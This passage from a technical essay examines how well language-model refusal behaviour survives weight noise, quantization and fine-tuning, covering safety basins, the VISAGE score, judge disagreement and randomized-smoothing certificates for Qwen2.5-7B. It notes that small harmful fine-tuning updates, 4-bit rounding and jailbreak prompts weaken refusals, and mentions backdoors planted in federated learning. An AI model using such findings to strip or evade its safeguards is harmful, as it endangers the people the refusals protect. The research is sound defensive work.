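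This produces a complete certificate for the network with 10,000 hidden units in the previous section, which has 20,000 weights and a margin of 1. With σ = 0.117, the noise moves the weights more than 17.2 from their starting values with probability one in two million. Within that distance, the slope is at most √2 + 0.172, or 1.586. The mean margin stays at exactly 1 because positive and negative errors cancel, so the probability that the margin falls by 1 is at most one in two million. The network therefore keeps its decision with probability at least 0.999999. The noise typically has length 16.5, compared with the network's worst-case radius of 0.70.

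For ResNet18, a similar proof would need a bound on the slope throughout a ball of radius 2, and nobody has shown that 798 is such a bound. Multiplying layer norms would give a valid bound, but it would probably be so large that the permitted σ would be tiny.

The average squared length of the gradient under the noise is easier to measure than the steepest slope. By the Gaussian Poincaré inequality, which Tropp's notes also cover, the variance of f is at most σ² times this average. But the variance only weakly limits the probability of rare events. Guaranteeing a failure rate of one in a million from the mean and variance alone would require a mean margin 1,000 standard deviations above zero, compared with 5.3 in the concentration inequality.

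### Pass/fail scores have no Lipschitz constant

Chen and colleagues apply the inequality, which they adapt from a textbook by Wainwright, to a benchmark score. They want to show that one noisy copy of a model will score about as well as the average copy. Under their bound, with probability at least 1 − δ, a single copy scores no more than 𝓛σ√(2 ln(1/δ)) below the mean, where 𝓛 is the Lipschitz constant of the score as a function of the weights.

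However, their score averages pass/fail judgements, so with 500 prompts and greedy decoding it can only move in steps of 0.002. At weights where one answer switches from safe to unsafe, an arbitrarily small change moves the score by a full step, so no finite 𝓛 exists unless the score is constant. The theorem is true but uninformative for this score. Their results about the average score under noise do not depend on the theorem.

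Suppose that all 500 answers are safe at 90% of noise draws and all are unsafe at the other 10%. The mean score is 0.9, yet one copy in ten scores zero. Without a continuity assumption, a mean of 0.9 guarantees only that at most 20% of copies score 0.5 or less. Chen and colleagues report that testing a single copy gave results comparable to testing several. This is empirical evidence of concentration in the models they tried, not a consequence of the theorem.

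They also found that scores based on likelihood change smoothly with the weights, even where the pass/fail score stays flat and then collapses. A certificate should therefore use a continuous quantity, and the margin is the natural choice. Another option is the expected score when the model samples its answers. Its Lipschitz constant is at most LT for answers of up to T tokens, by the bound on long answers in the previous section, where L is the constant for the logits. With L = 564 and T = 500, the bound is 282,000. Keeping the fall in expected score below 0.1 with a failure probability of one in a million would require σ to be under 7 × 10⁻⁸.

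### Many prompts at once

So far the guarantee covers one decision. For a list of prompts, the probability that at least one fails is at most the sum of their failure probabilities (the union bound). A total of one in a million across 500 prompts allows two in a billion for each. If every prompt had ResNet18's margin and constant, σ would only have to fall from 0.00061 to 0.00050. The same method covers long answers under greedy decoding, with one margin for each token. For 500 answers of 200 tokens each, or 100,000 decisions, σ would have to fall to 0.00045.

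Covering more prompts reduces σ only slightly because σ depends on their number through the square root of a logarithm. Even covering every possible text of 1,000 tokens, with 32,000 choices for each token, would reduce σ by a factor of only 27. The main obstacle is that each of those texts would need a mean margin of 2.55. A language model always has some prompts on which two tokens are nearly tied, and some on which it already complies with a harmful request. A developer therefore has to choose a list of prompts on which the margins are large, and the guarantee covers only those prompts.

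The developer can also avoid the union bound by applying the inequality directly to the smallest of several L-Lipschitz margins, which is itself L-Lipschitz. However, the mean of the smallest margin is lower than the smallest of the individual means, and the developer has to estimate it separately.

### Correlated errors and rounding errors

The inequality as stated requires independent errors of equal variance. It also holds for Gaussian errors that are correlated or have unequal variances, if σ instead denotes the largest standard deviation of the noise in any direction. When the errors are independent, this is the standard deviation of the noise on the noisiest weight.

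Correlated noise can do much more harm. Suppose a fault shifts all eleven million weights of ResNet18 by the same random amount. The noise on each weight has the same standard deviation as before, but the standard deviation along the direction in which all weights rise together is √d times larger, or 3,317σ. Random noise then loses its advantage over a worst-case update, because it always lies along one line.

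Rounding errors are bounded, so they are not Gaussian. Vershynin, in *High-Dimensional Probability*, extends the inequality to noise spread uniformly over a cube by treating each uniform error as a function of a Gaussian one. For independent errors spread uniformly over an interval of width w, the inequality holds with about 0.40w in place of σ. ResNet18 could then tolerate a rounding step of about 0.0015, given the same two premises and assuming that its rounding errors behave like independent draws.

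Other bounded noise can behave worse. Vershynin gives a version for independent errors with any bounded distribution, but only for convex functions, and the margin of a deep network is generally not convex. Without convexity, the bound can fail. Suppose every error is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let f be the distance from the noise vector to the nearest vector of +1s and −1s whose entries sum to zero or less. This function is 1-Lipschitz. With eleven million weights, f is zero for about half of all draws and typically around 80 for the rest, whereas under Gaussian noise a 1-Lipschitz function would vary by only a few units.

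### Almost every noisy copy is close to an unsafe one

The same geometry also limits what a random-noise guarantee can imply about deliberate updates. Call a setting of the weights unsafe if the model fails the chosen safety test there, and let p be the probability that a noise draw lands on an unsafe setting. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality gives a lower bound on how many draws lie near one. If q is the share of draws within distance r of an unsafe setting, then

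Φ⁻¹(q) ≥ Φ⁻¹(p) + r/σ,

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian number is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse.

If one noisy copy in a million is unsafe, p = 10⁻⁶ and Φ⁻¹(p) = −4.75. Reaching q = 0.99, where Φ⁻¹(q) = 2.33, requires r = 7.1σ, so 99% of noisy copies lie within 7.1σ of an unsafe setting. By comparison, the noise itself is about 84,000σ long for a model with seven billion weights. If σ = 0.003, a further update of length 0.021 would be enough to make almost any of the noisy copies unsafe, if someone could find the right direction.

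Equality holds when the unsafe settings fill a half-space, the region on one side of a flat boundary. Any other shape with the same probability brings the unsafe settings closer to the other draws. Vershynin derives concentration from this fact by considering the half of all draws on which f is at or below its median. Nearly every draw lies within a few σ of that half, so f, being Lipschitz, seldom rises far above its median. The same reasoning applied to −f shows that f seldom falls far below it.

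Making unsafe settings rarer does little to keep noisy copies far from them. For 99% of noisy copies to be more than 837σ (1% of the length of the noise) from every unsafe setting, the probability of an unsafe draw would have to be below 10^−150,000, which no sampling test could establish.

The trained weights are at the centre of the noise, so they are not a typical draw and can be much farther from the unsafe region than one. If the unsafe settings form a half-space with probability one in a million, the nearest of them is 4.75σ from the trained weights. If instead the model is unsafe only when the noise is longer than about σ(√d + 3.4), the probability is again about one in a million and almost every draw is within a few σ of the unsafe region, but the trained weights are 84,000σ away.

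### The parallel with adversarial examples

Researchers have used similar arguments to explain adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly and deliberately so that a classifier gives the wrong answer. If inputs were distributed like Gaussian noise in thousands of dimensions and a classifier failed on a small share of them, almost every input would be close to one on which it fails. Chen and colleagues compare changes to weights with adversarial examples, citing Daniely and Shacham (2020) and Bubeck and colleagues (2021). In their account, a high-dimensional space very probably contains some direction that causes rapid damage, although most directions are safe.

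They add that the worst direction may be more harmful in language models because these models have far more weights than earlier networks. Isoperimetry alone does not support this, because the distance of 7.1σ is the same for any number of weights and only the length of the random noise grows with √d. A larger model could tolerate much longer random updates without being any easier to break with a deliberate one.

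The argument is stronger for weights than for inputs in that an experimenter who adds Gaussian noise to the weights satisfies its assumption exactly. Real images do not follow a Gaussian distribution, so applying the argument to them is open to dispute. The argument is weaker for weights in that developers usually release the trained weights themselves, not a noisy copy, whereas the typical inputs covered by the theorem are the ones people actually use.
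Determining whether the trained weights are close to an unsafe setting requires a direct search. Chen and colleagues used gradient steps to search for the most damaging direction, and every capability they tested had collapsed at the smallest distance they plotted.

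## Measuring how much random noise safety behaviour survives

The concentration inequality needs a limit on the slope of the margin, and nobody has proved one for a large language model. Sampling doesn't need this limit. A developer adds random noise to the weights, tests the noisy copy, and repeats this many times with fresh noise. The number of failures gives an upper limit on how often such copies fail. The method works for any model and any pass/fail test, including tests based on safety scores that jump when one answer changes.

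### From a count of failures to a bound

Let p be the unknown share of noisy copies that fail the test. If the copies are drawn independently, all n pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. At p = 3/n this is about e⁻³, or 5%, and it is smaller for any larger p. A developer who sees no failures in n draws can say with 95% confidence that p is at most about 3/n. A thousand draws without a failure give a bound of 0.3%, and lowering the bound to one in a million takes three million draws without a failure.

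The Clopper-Pearson interval extends this to any number of failures. Its upper limit is the value of p at which k or fewer failures in n draws would have a 5% probability. One failure in a thousand draws gives an upper limit of 0.47%, and ten failures give 1.7%. The method uses the exact binomial distribution, so it remains valid when failures are rare and the usual bell-curve approximation is inaccurate.

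The confidence level assumes that the developer chose the noise level σ in advance. Someone who tries ten levels and reports the largest one that passes has had ten chances to pass by luck. Dividing the 5% among the ten levels corrects for this and raises the bound for a clean run from 3.0/n to 5.3/n.

### One noise draw for each benchmark, or one for each prompt

Chen and colleagues use the interval in two ways. In their strict version, they add noise in one random direction per trial and score the noisy model on the whole benchmark. The trial succeeds only if the score is as good as the best they observed. The interval then bounds the share of directions that leave the score intact. With the two-sided 99% interval they use, 51 directions without a failure would be enough to show that this share exceeds 90%.

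In the soft version, each trial draws fresh noise and a random prompt, and succeeds if that one answer is safe. Each trial takes far less computation, but the resulting interval bounds a different quantity, the safety score averaged over both noise and prompts. It therefore can't show whether failures are spread across all noisy copies of the model or concentrated in a few.

Reusing a noisy copy for several prompts makes the calculation invalid. Suppose a developer makes 100 noisy copies, asks each of them 500 prompts and sees no unsafe answers. The developer has 50,000 answers but only 100 noise draws. If failures tend to affect a whole copy at once, the results support an upper bound on the failure rate of about 3% (3/100), rather than 0.006% (3/50,000).

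Chen and colleagues use 100,000 samples and a 99% confidence level. With that many independent samples, an observed safety score of about 0.9025 is enough to show at this confidence level that the true average is above 0.9. Sampling error then matters much less than the judge's mistakes, which the confidence interval does not cover.

### Safety basins and the VISAGE score

In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) introduced the term "safety basin" for the region around a model's weights in which random changes leave its safety level roughly intact. They tested four chat models with seven or eight billion weights: LLaMA2, LLaMA3, Mistral and Vicuna. For each model, they drew a random direction and rescaled it so that its norm in each layer matched the norm of that layer's weights. They then added α times this direction to the weights, with α between −0.5 and 0.5.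 At α = 0.1, each layer's weights change by 10% of their norm.

At each of 20 steps, the model responded to 80 harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard benchmark, and a program searched the responses for refusal phrases. In all four models, the attack success rate stayed low near α = 0 and then rose abruptly. The basin also appeared with a second set of prompts, and when Llama Guard 2, a language model trained to classify content as safe or unsafe, judged the responses. The basin was wider for a LLaMA2 model with 13 billion weights than for the 7-billion-weight model.

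Their VISAGE score condenses the curve into a single number:

VISAGE = average of (100 − attack success rate) over α between −0.5 and 0.5,

with the attack success rate in percent and the result averaged over three random directions. LLaMA2 scored 85.3 and Mistral 82.0. Vicuna's score is 73.3 in one table and 77.4 in another, but it ranks last of the four either way. Without any noise the four models were hard to tell apart, since all of them complied with 2.5% of requests or fewer.

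The VISAGE score depends heavily on the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. Removing the prompt lowered the score of an earlier version of Mistral from 74.1 to 20.8. The score's definition counts only points where the attack success rate is below its maximum. Taken literally, this leaves out points where every attack succeeds, so a narrow, deep basin could score as well as a wide one. Peng and colleagues describe VISAGE as an average depth and leave a measure of width to future work.

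VISAGE is meant to predict how much safety a model will lose in fine-tuning. The evidence that it does is thin. In a comparison of two models, the one with the higher VISAGE score complied with 85% of requests after training on ten harmful examples, and the other complied with 89%.

Noise can also make a model safer. Peng and colleagues tried six prompts from a public collection of jailbreaks that had been optimised to break LLaMA2, and four of them worked. Slightly perturbed copies of the model resisted these prompts better. Such prompts are fitted closely to one setting of the weights. Six prompts are too few to measure the effect.

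### How wide the basin is in Qwen2.5-7B

Chen and colleagues added noise of the same absolute size to every weight in Llama-3.1, Qwen2.5 and Mistral models with seven or eight billion weights. They measured safety with AdvBench and also tested general knowledge, mathematics and coding. All four had basins. The safety basin was about as wide as the general knowledge basin in Llama and Qwen, but much narrower in Mistral.

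Their most detailed results are for Qwen2.5-7B, but the paper gives different values of σ for them in different places.

| Result for Qwen2.5-7B on AdvBench | σ as printed | σ that fits the other figures |
|---|---|---|
| Over 90% of directions leave the safety score intact | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Over 65% of directions leave it intact | 0.02 | 0.002 |
| The average safety score under noise is at least 0.9 | 0.03 in one passage, 0.003 in another | 0.003 |

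The smaller values are probably correct, and the larger ones too big by a factor of ten. The noise range for the strict test ends at 0.003, and the reported basin length, 250.99, is 0.003 times the square root of seven billion. Along the direction the paper tabulates, the safety score is a perfect 1 only up to 0.001, and the coding score falls from 0.88 to 0.54 at 0.0045 and to zero at 0.006. A model that cannot write working code at 0.006 is unlikely to have an almost intact safety score at 0.03.

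On this reading, noise of length 84 leaves the safety score unchanged in most directions, while noise of length 251 may make as many as a tenth of the answers unsafe. "The basin" can refer to either level, though they differ by a factor of three. Randomized smoothing also uses the 0.9 average at σ = 0.003 as the starting point for its certified radius.

A model's answers can change while it stays in the basin. Chen and colleagues asked nine noisy copies for a plan to hack a government database and decoded the answers greedily. The copies they show all refused, but in different words, and one also offered cybersecurity advice. A certificate based on token margins would have failed at the first changed word, which helps explain why safety behaviour survives so much more noise than margin bounds can guarantee.

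Larger models had wider basins. Among six Qwen2.5 models, the 0.5-billion-weight model had no clear basin, and the 32-billion model's basin was nearly twice as wide as the 7-billion model's. Width here is the noise level per weight, and the 32-billion model also has more weights, so the total length of the noise vector it tolerated was about four times as large. However, each model's landscape shows only one random direction, and the 99% confidence statement applies only to Qwen2.5-7B.

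### Flat scores and sloping likelihoods

Peng and colleagues and Chen and colleagues both found a basin for safety, but they disagree about other abilities. Peng and colleagues concluded that the basin shape is specific to safety, because scores on three subjects from MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, changed gradually with noise. Chen and colleagues found basins for every ability. They attribute the disagreement to the choice of metric, because likelihood scores, which are based on the probability of reference answers, do not stay flat even under small amounts of noise. This explanation can apply only to the ability tests, since Peng and colleagues judged safety by refusal phrases.

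The same network can produce both curves. Suppose the margin for refusing falls steadily from 5 to −5 as noise increases. Under greedy decoding, the model refuses until the margin reaches zero and then complies, so the score stays flat and then drops, even though the log-probability of refusing falls from the start. Chen and colleagues argue that thresholding is only part of the explanation, because their noisy models changed their wording but still refused.

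The likelihood curve therefore shows a loss of margin that the pass/fail curve does not. Two models may both score 1 at σ = 0.001 even though one has lost most of its margin. But experiments with quantized models show that likelihood on ordinary text is a poor substitute for a safety test.

### Ordinary quantization compared with noise

*Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) reviews earlier studies of how quantization affects safety. It describes the results as inconclusive for models rounded after training, but reports that methods that continue training with rounding applied tend to degrade safety.

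In *Aligned but Fragile*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared the effects of rounding the weights of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and adding random noise to them. They measured general damage by perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting ordinary text. Rounding the weights to 4 bits raised perplexity from 8.3 to 9.0 and the share of harmful requests that succeeded from 10.7% to 21.0%. The mildest noise they tested raised perplexity more, to 10.4, but raised the success rate only to 14.7%. Rounding therefore reduced safety more relative to the damage it did to the model's predictions. The paper gives the noise levels as σ = 1 to 2 without a unit. A standard deviation of 1 per weight would destroy any such model, so the unit must be much smaller, perhaps a thousandth.

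*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) reports the largest effects, from tests of 45 quantized builds of six models. In nine builds, the refusal rate fell by 12 to 68 percentage points while a standard measure of text quality fell by less than two points or improved. Seven of the nine used AWQ or GPTQ, two methods that use sample text to choose the 4-bit values. With Q4_K_M, a popular format for personal computers that uses about five bits per weight, the refusal rate scored by a language-model judge never changed by more than three points. A second judge relabelled 11,470 answers and did not overturn any of the dangerous cases.

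Rounding a model's weights to 4 bits might make it refuse less because any weight change of that size weakens refusal, or because of the particular pattern of the rounding errors. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, separated these explanations in two models with about three billion weights by comparing the 4-bit versions with copies that had random errors of the same size. The rounding error was about 9% of the norm of a typical weight matrix. Kaya made three of the copies by shuffling the real errors and three by drawing Gaussian noise.

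On 400 jailbreak prompts, Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45.0% at full precision and 34.8% after 4-bit rounding. Compliance in the six random copies changed by −1.1 points on average, with individual changes ranging from −7.3 to +6.5. Rounding had the opposite effect on Qwen2.5-3B when Kaya wrote the first eight tokens of a compliant answer for it. The model then gave harmful content in 18.0% of cases at full precision and 24.2% after 4-bit rounding, while the rate in the random copies changed by only +0.4 points on average.

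Kaya also multiplied the real rounding error by −1, ½ and 2. Behaviour changed roughly in proportion, and reversing the error reversed the estimated direction of the shift, so the shifts are not a general reaction to any disturbance of that size. It is less clear that rounding errors as a class are worse than random ones, because if behaviour responds almost linearly, reversing a single random error would also reverse its effect. In each model, the real build shifted further in its direction than all six random copies, but a seventh random copy would do the same one time in seven.

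A noise test should not reuse a few random copies for many prompts, because many prompts seem to shift together within a copy. About one label in six changed in Llama's 4-bit build. If labels changed independently at that rate, compliance would vary by about 2 points between copies, but it varied by about 5 points across the six random copies.

Averages can also hide changes in individual answers. Rounding to 8 bits left the likelihood of ordinary text almost unchanged and did not significantly change the rate of harmful answers in any of Kaya's three models. Yet between 3% and 10% of the prompts received a different label, with changes in both directions. Halving Llama's 4-bit rounding error made the model 5.8 points less compliant but barely changed the likelihood of ordinary text, so a developer who checked only likelihood would have missed the change in compliance.

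Kaya and Kadadekar got different results for AWQ and GPTQ on the same base model, Llama-3.2-3B. Kadadekar found that each method lowered refusal by more than 20 points. Kaya found that AWQ made no significant difference to compliance and that GPTQ reduced it by 5.2 points. Both found little change with Q4_K_M. The two studies used different prompts and produced their builds with different software, so a method's name is not enough to predict its effect. A noise test can't determine the effect on a particular build either, so the build itself has to go through the safety test.

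### Judging garbled answers

Enough noise turns any model's output into nonsense, and judges differ in how they score nonsense. A program that searches for refusal phrases finds none and records a successful attack. At α = ±0.5, Peng and colleagues' LLaMA2 produced strings of unconnected words, which their main measure would count as compliance with a harmful request. This kind of program can also record false refusals. A base model with no safety training sometimes repeated its system prompt, and the program counted the prompt's safety language as a refusal.

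Peng and colleagues checked whether garbled text explains the edge of the basin. LLaMA2 remained fluent up to about α = 0.4 in either direction. At α = −0.25, it solved a simple arithmetic problem but also began a tutorial on creating computer viruses, so it had stopped refusing while still fluent. At α = +0.25 along the same line, it still refused. The basin edge therefore reflects a real loss of safety in this model, but the outer part of the range that VISAGE averages over mixes unsafe answers with nonsense.

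Liu and colleagues found that judges can diverge widely on the same answers. They added noise to a model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing a text, instead of to its weights. They then scored the answers with a classifier from HarmBench, another benchmark of harmful requests, with Llama Guard 3, and with a search for refusal phrases. The three attack success rates were 10.7%, 8.3% and 13.3% for the original model, and 23%, 63% and 56% at the highest noise level. Between the two highest levels, the HarmBench figure fell slightly while the other two rose steeply. One explanation is that the HarmBench classifier checks for the specific harmful behaviour the prompt requested, which a badly damaged model can no longer produce.

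Kaya's judge had a separate label for incoherent answers and did not count them as harmful. This is the better practice, because a model that can no longer write coherently is not dangerous in the way a fluent, compliant one is. Kaya found harmful content in 38% of Qwen2.5-3B's answers when reading them, but the judge found it in only 21%. Many answers were cut off at the 128-token limit just as they began to comply, and the judge tended not to count these as harmful. A noise test that reported refusals, coherent compliance and incoherent text separately would show at which noise level a model is most dangerous.

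### Whether longer pre-training widens the basin

Pre-training is the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found that extending this stage can make a model more sensitive to changes in its weights. After instruction tuning, a one-billion-weight model pre-trained on 3 trillion tokens did over 2% worse on several benchmarks than one pre-trained on 2.3 trillion. They attribute this to a steady increase in sensitivity to many kinds of modification, including fine-tuning.

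Chen and colleagues saw the opposite trend when they pre-trained a GPT-2 model with 127 million weights. Its basin widened gradually throughout training. They suggest that continuing to train after the loss stops improving may make a model more robust. They describe the two papers as complementary but do not resolve the conflict.

The two results may differ because the models were trained for different lengths of time. Chen and colleagues trained on about 160 tokens per weight, about eight times the common "Chinchilla" rule of thumb of roughly 20. Springer and colleagues used models trained on 2,300 and 3,000 tokens per weight. Basins could widen early in training and narrow much later, but nobody has followed one model through both ranges. Neither group measured refusals, which models learn mainly after pre-training, so the effect of longer pre-training on the safety basin is still unknown.

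## Extending a noise test to every small update by randomized smoothing

A noise test measures how a model behaves after random changes to its weights, but attackers and training runs do not change weights at random. Randomized smoothing extends the result of a noise test to every update up to a certain length, including the most damaging one. This requires the developer to run the model as in the test, adding fresh Gaussian noise to the weights before each answer.

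The method works because adding noise to the weights makes a slightly updated model hard to distinguish from the original. Noisy copies of the original model are distributed around its weights θ, and noisy copies of the updated model are distributed in the same way around θ + Δθ. If the update is a tenth as long as σ, the two distributions overlap by 96%, whatever the direction of the update and the number of weights. The average of any score between 0 and 1 can therefore differ between the two distributions by at most 0.04.

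### How averaging limits the slope

Let S(θ) be a score between 0 and 1, such as the safety score, and let S̄(θ) be the average of S(θ + ε) over Gaussian noise ε. Even if S is a pass/fail score with no finite Lipschitz constant, S̄ always has one, because moving θ only shifts the bell curve that weights the average, and the bell curve is smooth. Differentiating the bell curve instead of the score gives, for any direction u of length 1,

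slope of S̄ along u = E[ S(θ + ε) (ε·u) ] / σ².

Here ε·u is the component of the noise along u, which is Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The slope is largest if S equals 1 wherever this component is positive and 0 wherever it is negative. In that case the average inside the brackets is σ/√(2π), so for every score and every direction

slope of S̄ ≤ 1/(σ√(2π)), or about 0.4/σ.

*Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) proves a version with a constant twice as large, because one step of the proof uses only the fact that the score's absolute value is at most 1. The smaller constant is implicit in *Deterministic Gaussian Averaged Neural Networks* (2020), which proves that two averaged scores cannot reverse order until the change is at least σ√(π/2) times the gap between them. Chen and colleagues use the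 smaller constant in the first of their two bounds on fine-tuning.

### The stronger bound and why nobody can improve it

The slope can reach 0.4/σ only when the average score is one half. If the average is p, the slope is steepest when S is 1 on the fraction p of draws with the largest components along u, and 0 on the rest. The slope is then φ(z)/σ, where z = Φ⁻¹(p), Φ is the Gaussian probability from the isoperimetric inequality, and φ is the height of the bell curve. At p = 0.9 the slope is 0.18/σ, and it approaches zero as p approaches 1.

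The bound becomes simpler if we track z instead of p. A small change in p changes z by 1/φ(z) times as much, so the two factors of φ(z) cancel and z never changes faster than 1/σ per unit of distance. An update therefore lowers z by at most ‖Δθ‖/σ, which gives

S̄(θ + Δθ) ≥ Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖Δθ‖/σ ).

The smoothed score stays above one half for every update shorter than σΦ⁻¹(p), the certified radius. This holds for any network, whatever its architecture, size or Lipschitz constant. If p is only a lower limit from a noise test, the bound still holds with the confidence of that test.

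Salman and colleagues derived the bound in this way. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter had proved it earlier, in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), by finding the model that does worst after a given update among all those with smoothed score p. In that model, the unsafe weights fill a half-space whose boundary is at distance σΦ⁻¹(p) from θ. Only the component of the noise perpendicular to the boundary affects whether a noisy copy is safe, so the copy is safe with probability p. An update of length r straight towards the boundary reduces the distance to σΦ⁻¹(p) − r, and the probability of a safe copy becomes Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ), which equals the bound.

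A guarantee based only on σ and p must therefore allow for this case, so it cannot be improved without more information about the model. The two-weight model with margin 2 has this kind of flat boundary, which is why updates of length 1 and 2 could lower its smoothed refusal rate to exactly 84.1% and 50%.

### From noisy images to noisy weights

Cohen and colleagues added the noise to images, not weights, to protect classifiers against adversarial examples. Their smoothed classifier labels many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common label. On ImageNet, a standard test with a thousand kinds of object, the classifier was 67% accurate with noise of σ = 0.25. They could certify 49% of the test images as correctly labelled under every change shorter than 0.5. With σ = 1, they could certify 12% of images against changes shorter than 3, but accuracy without an attack dropped to 44%.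 Each certificate required 100,000 noisy copies and took 110 seconds. Salman and colleagues trained the underlying network against attacks on its smoothed version, which raised the share certified at 0.5 from 49% to 56%.

Later work applied the method to language and vision models by adding noise to other inputs. SmoothLLM randomly alters the prompt, and *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) describes it as the first formal certificate against jailbreaks. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) adds noise to an image and has an oracle classify the model's text about it, much as a judge turns answers into a safety score. These certificates hold only for fixed weights, so they do not cover fine-tuning.

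Xie, Chen and colleagues (2021) moved the noise to the weights in *CRFL*, which they describe as the first work to do so. They studied federated learning, in which many participants train copies of a model on their own data and a server averages the results. A malicious participant can plant a backdoor, a pattern that makes the finished model give a chosen wrong answer. To defend against this, the server limits the length of the weight vector and adds Gaussian noise in each round. The finished model answers by majority vote among 1,000 noisy copies.

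Their certificate limits the size of the backdoor pattern in the training data, so nobody has to measure the resulting update. It bounds the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how easily one can tell two distributions apart, between the noisy models trained with and without the backdoor. For two Gaussian distributions with the same σ and means that differ by Δθ, this divergence is ‖Δθ‖²/(2σ²), so the second half of their proof also gives a certified radius for direct changes to the weights. If 90% of noisy copies give one answer and 10% give another, the radius is 1.01σ, compared with 1.28σ from the exact bound.

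Xie and colleagues needed strong assumptions to relate the data to the weights. They assume a convex loss, which has no separate local minima where training could end up, but the loss of a deep network is not convex. They tested only logistic regression, a single-layer model.

*Certified Neural Network Watermarks with Randomized Smoothing* (Bansal, Chiang and colleagues, 2022) certified a learned behaviour, a watermark, against direct changes to a deep network's weights. To create the watermark, the owner trains the network to label a set of trigger images in an unusual way. If a suspect network gives the same labels, the owner has evidence that it is a copy. A thief may try to remove the watermark by fine-tuning, so the owner needs it to survive, as a developer needs refusals to survive.

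Bansal and colleagues used the median accuracy of the noisy copies on the trigger images instead of the average. After an update of length r, the new median is at least the Φ(−r/σ) quantile of the original copies' accuracies, which is the 16th percentile when r = σ. The median is a weaker measure of safety than the average because it can stay at 100% while almost half of the copies fail completely, whereas the average falls with every copy that fails.

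They trained a ResNet-18 under noise of up to σ = 1 on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, which lowered its ordinary accuracy from 89.3% to 86.0%. For trigger images with added text, the certified accuracy was 100% up to a radius of 0.6, 93% at 0.8, 51% at 1.0 and 5% at 1.2. Fine-tuning at a low learning rate moved the weights by 2.85 in the first pass through the data, and a rate ten times higher moved them by 19.9. Fine-tuning therefore moved the weights out of the certified region within the first pass, even in this favourable case of a small network trained for the purpose.

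### The certified radius for Qwen2.5-7B

Chen and colleagues applied the same theorem to language models that nobody had trained for it. Their example is Qwen2.5-7B, whose average safety score on AdvBench is at least 0.9 under noise with σ = 0.003. Since Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.28, the certified radius is

0.003 × 1.28 = 0.0038.

The guarantee weakens quickly as updates get longer. The smoothed score is certain to stay above 0.82 for updates of length 0.001, and above 0.61 for updates of length 0.003. The simpler bound, which uses a constant slope of 0.4/σ, gives a radius of only 0.0030.

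An update of length 0.0038, spread evenly over seven billion weights, changes each weight by about 5 × 10⁻⁸. Rounding the weights to store the model can change them more. Many models use a 16-bit number format (bfloat16) that rounds a weight of 0.02 with a typical error of about 0.00004. If every weight had an error of this size, rounding alone would be an update of length 3.

In their comparison with real fine-tuning, Chen and colleagues give a guaranteed radius of 0.01 for σ = 0.003. With p = 0.9, an update of that length could reduce the smoothed score to 0.02. A radius of 0.01 would fit σ = 0.01, which gives 0.0128, or a test at σ = 0.003 in which all 100,000 sampled answers were safe, which gives 0.0116. The discrepancy hardly affects the comparison, because every fine-tuning distance they measured is longer than either radius.

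| Change to Qwen2.5-7B | Length of the update | Multiple of the 0.0038 radius | Failure rate under noise that would certify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on harmful AdvBench examples | 0.071 | 18 | 10⁻¹²³ |
| Fine-tuning on Alpaca, learning rate 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.25 | 65 | 10⁻¹⁵¹⁰ |
| Fine-tuning on Alpaca, learning rate 10⁻⁵ | 3.14 | 820 | 10^−238,000 |
| Difference from the base model | 25.98 | 6,800 | 10^−16 million |
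| Difference from the official 1M version | 152.06 | 40,000 | 10^−560 million |

Alpaca is a public collection of ordinary instructions and answers, and the 1M version is the developer's own variant for very long texts. The lengths come from Chen and colleagues, and the last two columns are calculated from the bound. The last column gives the highest failure rate the smoothed model could have before the update and still qualify for a certificate of that length with σ = 0.003.

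The same theorem gives useful results for images because the image changes that matter are about as long as σ. Cohen and colleagues certified changes of length 0.5 to 3 with σ between 0.25 and 1. The updates in the table are between 24σ and about 50,000σ long.

### Why more samples or more noise do not close the gap

More samples give a more precise value of p. But if the true smoothed score is close to 0.9, unlimited sampling would still give a radius of about 0.0038.

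More sampling would add little to the certified radius even if the model never failed under noise, because n safe answers can only show that the failure rate is below a few divided by n. Cohen and colleagues point out that certifying a radius of 4σ takes on the order of 100,000 samples in this best case. The radius then grows roughly as σ√(2 ln n). With σ = 0.003 and 99% confidence, a billion samples, all safe, would certify a radius of 0.017, and a billion billion would certify 0.026. The longer Alpaca update has a length of 3.14, or 1,047σ. Covering it would require a failure rate of about e^(−548,000), where the exponent is half the square of 1,047, and no test could establish a rate that low.

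The radius is proportional to σ, so the developer could instead add more noise. With p at 0.9, a radius of 3.14 needs σ = 2.45, but the weights of such a model are typically a few hundredths in size. In the direction that Chen and colleagues tabulate, Qwen2.5-7B's coding score had fallen to zero by a noise level of 0.006. Even covering the AdvBench update of 0.071 would need σ = 0.055, about nine times that level.

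Less noise doesn't help either. At σ = 0.001 the model's safety score is almost perfect, but even 100,000 safe answers without a failure would certify a radius of only 0.0039, nearly the same as before. Larger models and models trained under noise tolerate more noise, but Chen and colleagues report gains of only about a factor of two in each case, while covering the longer Alpaca update would take a factor of about 800.

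A broken model can also receive a strong safety certificate. If the judge counts incoherent text as harmless, a model with ruined weights may score close to 1 at every noise level, and the certified radius then grows with σ without limit. The developer therefore has to test the model's usefulness at the same σ, to check that it isn't safe only because its output is incoherent.

### What the certificate covers

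For Qwen2.5-7B, the certificate covers the smoothed model's average safety score on AdvBench prompts. It does not apply when someone fine-tunes the published weights and runs them without noise.

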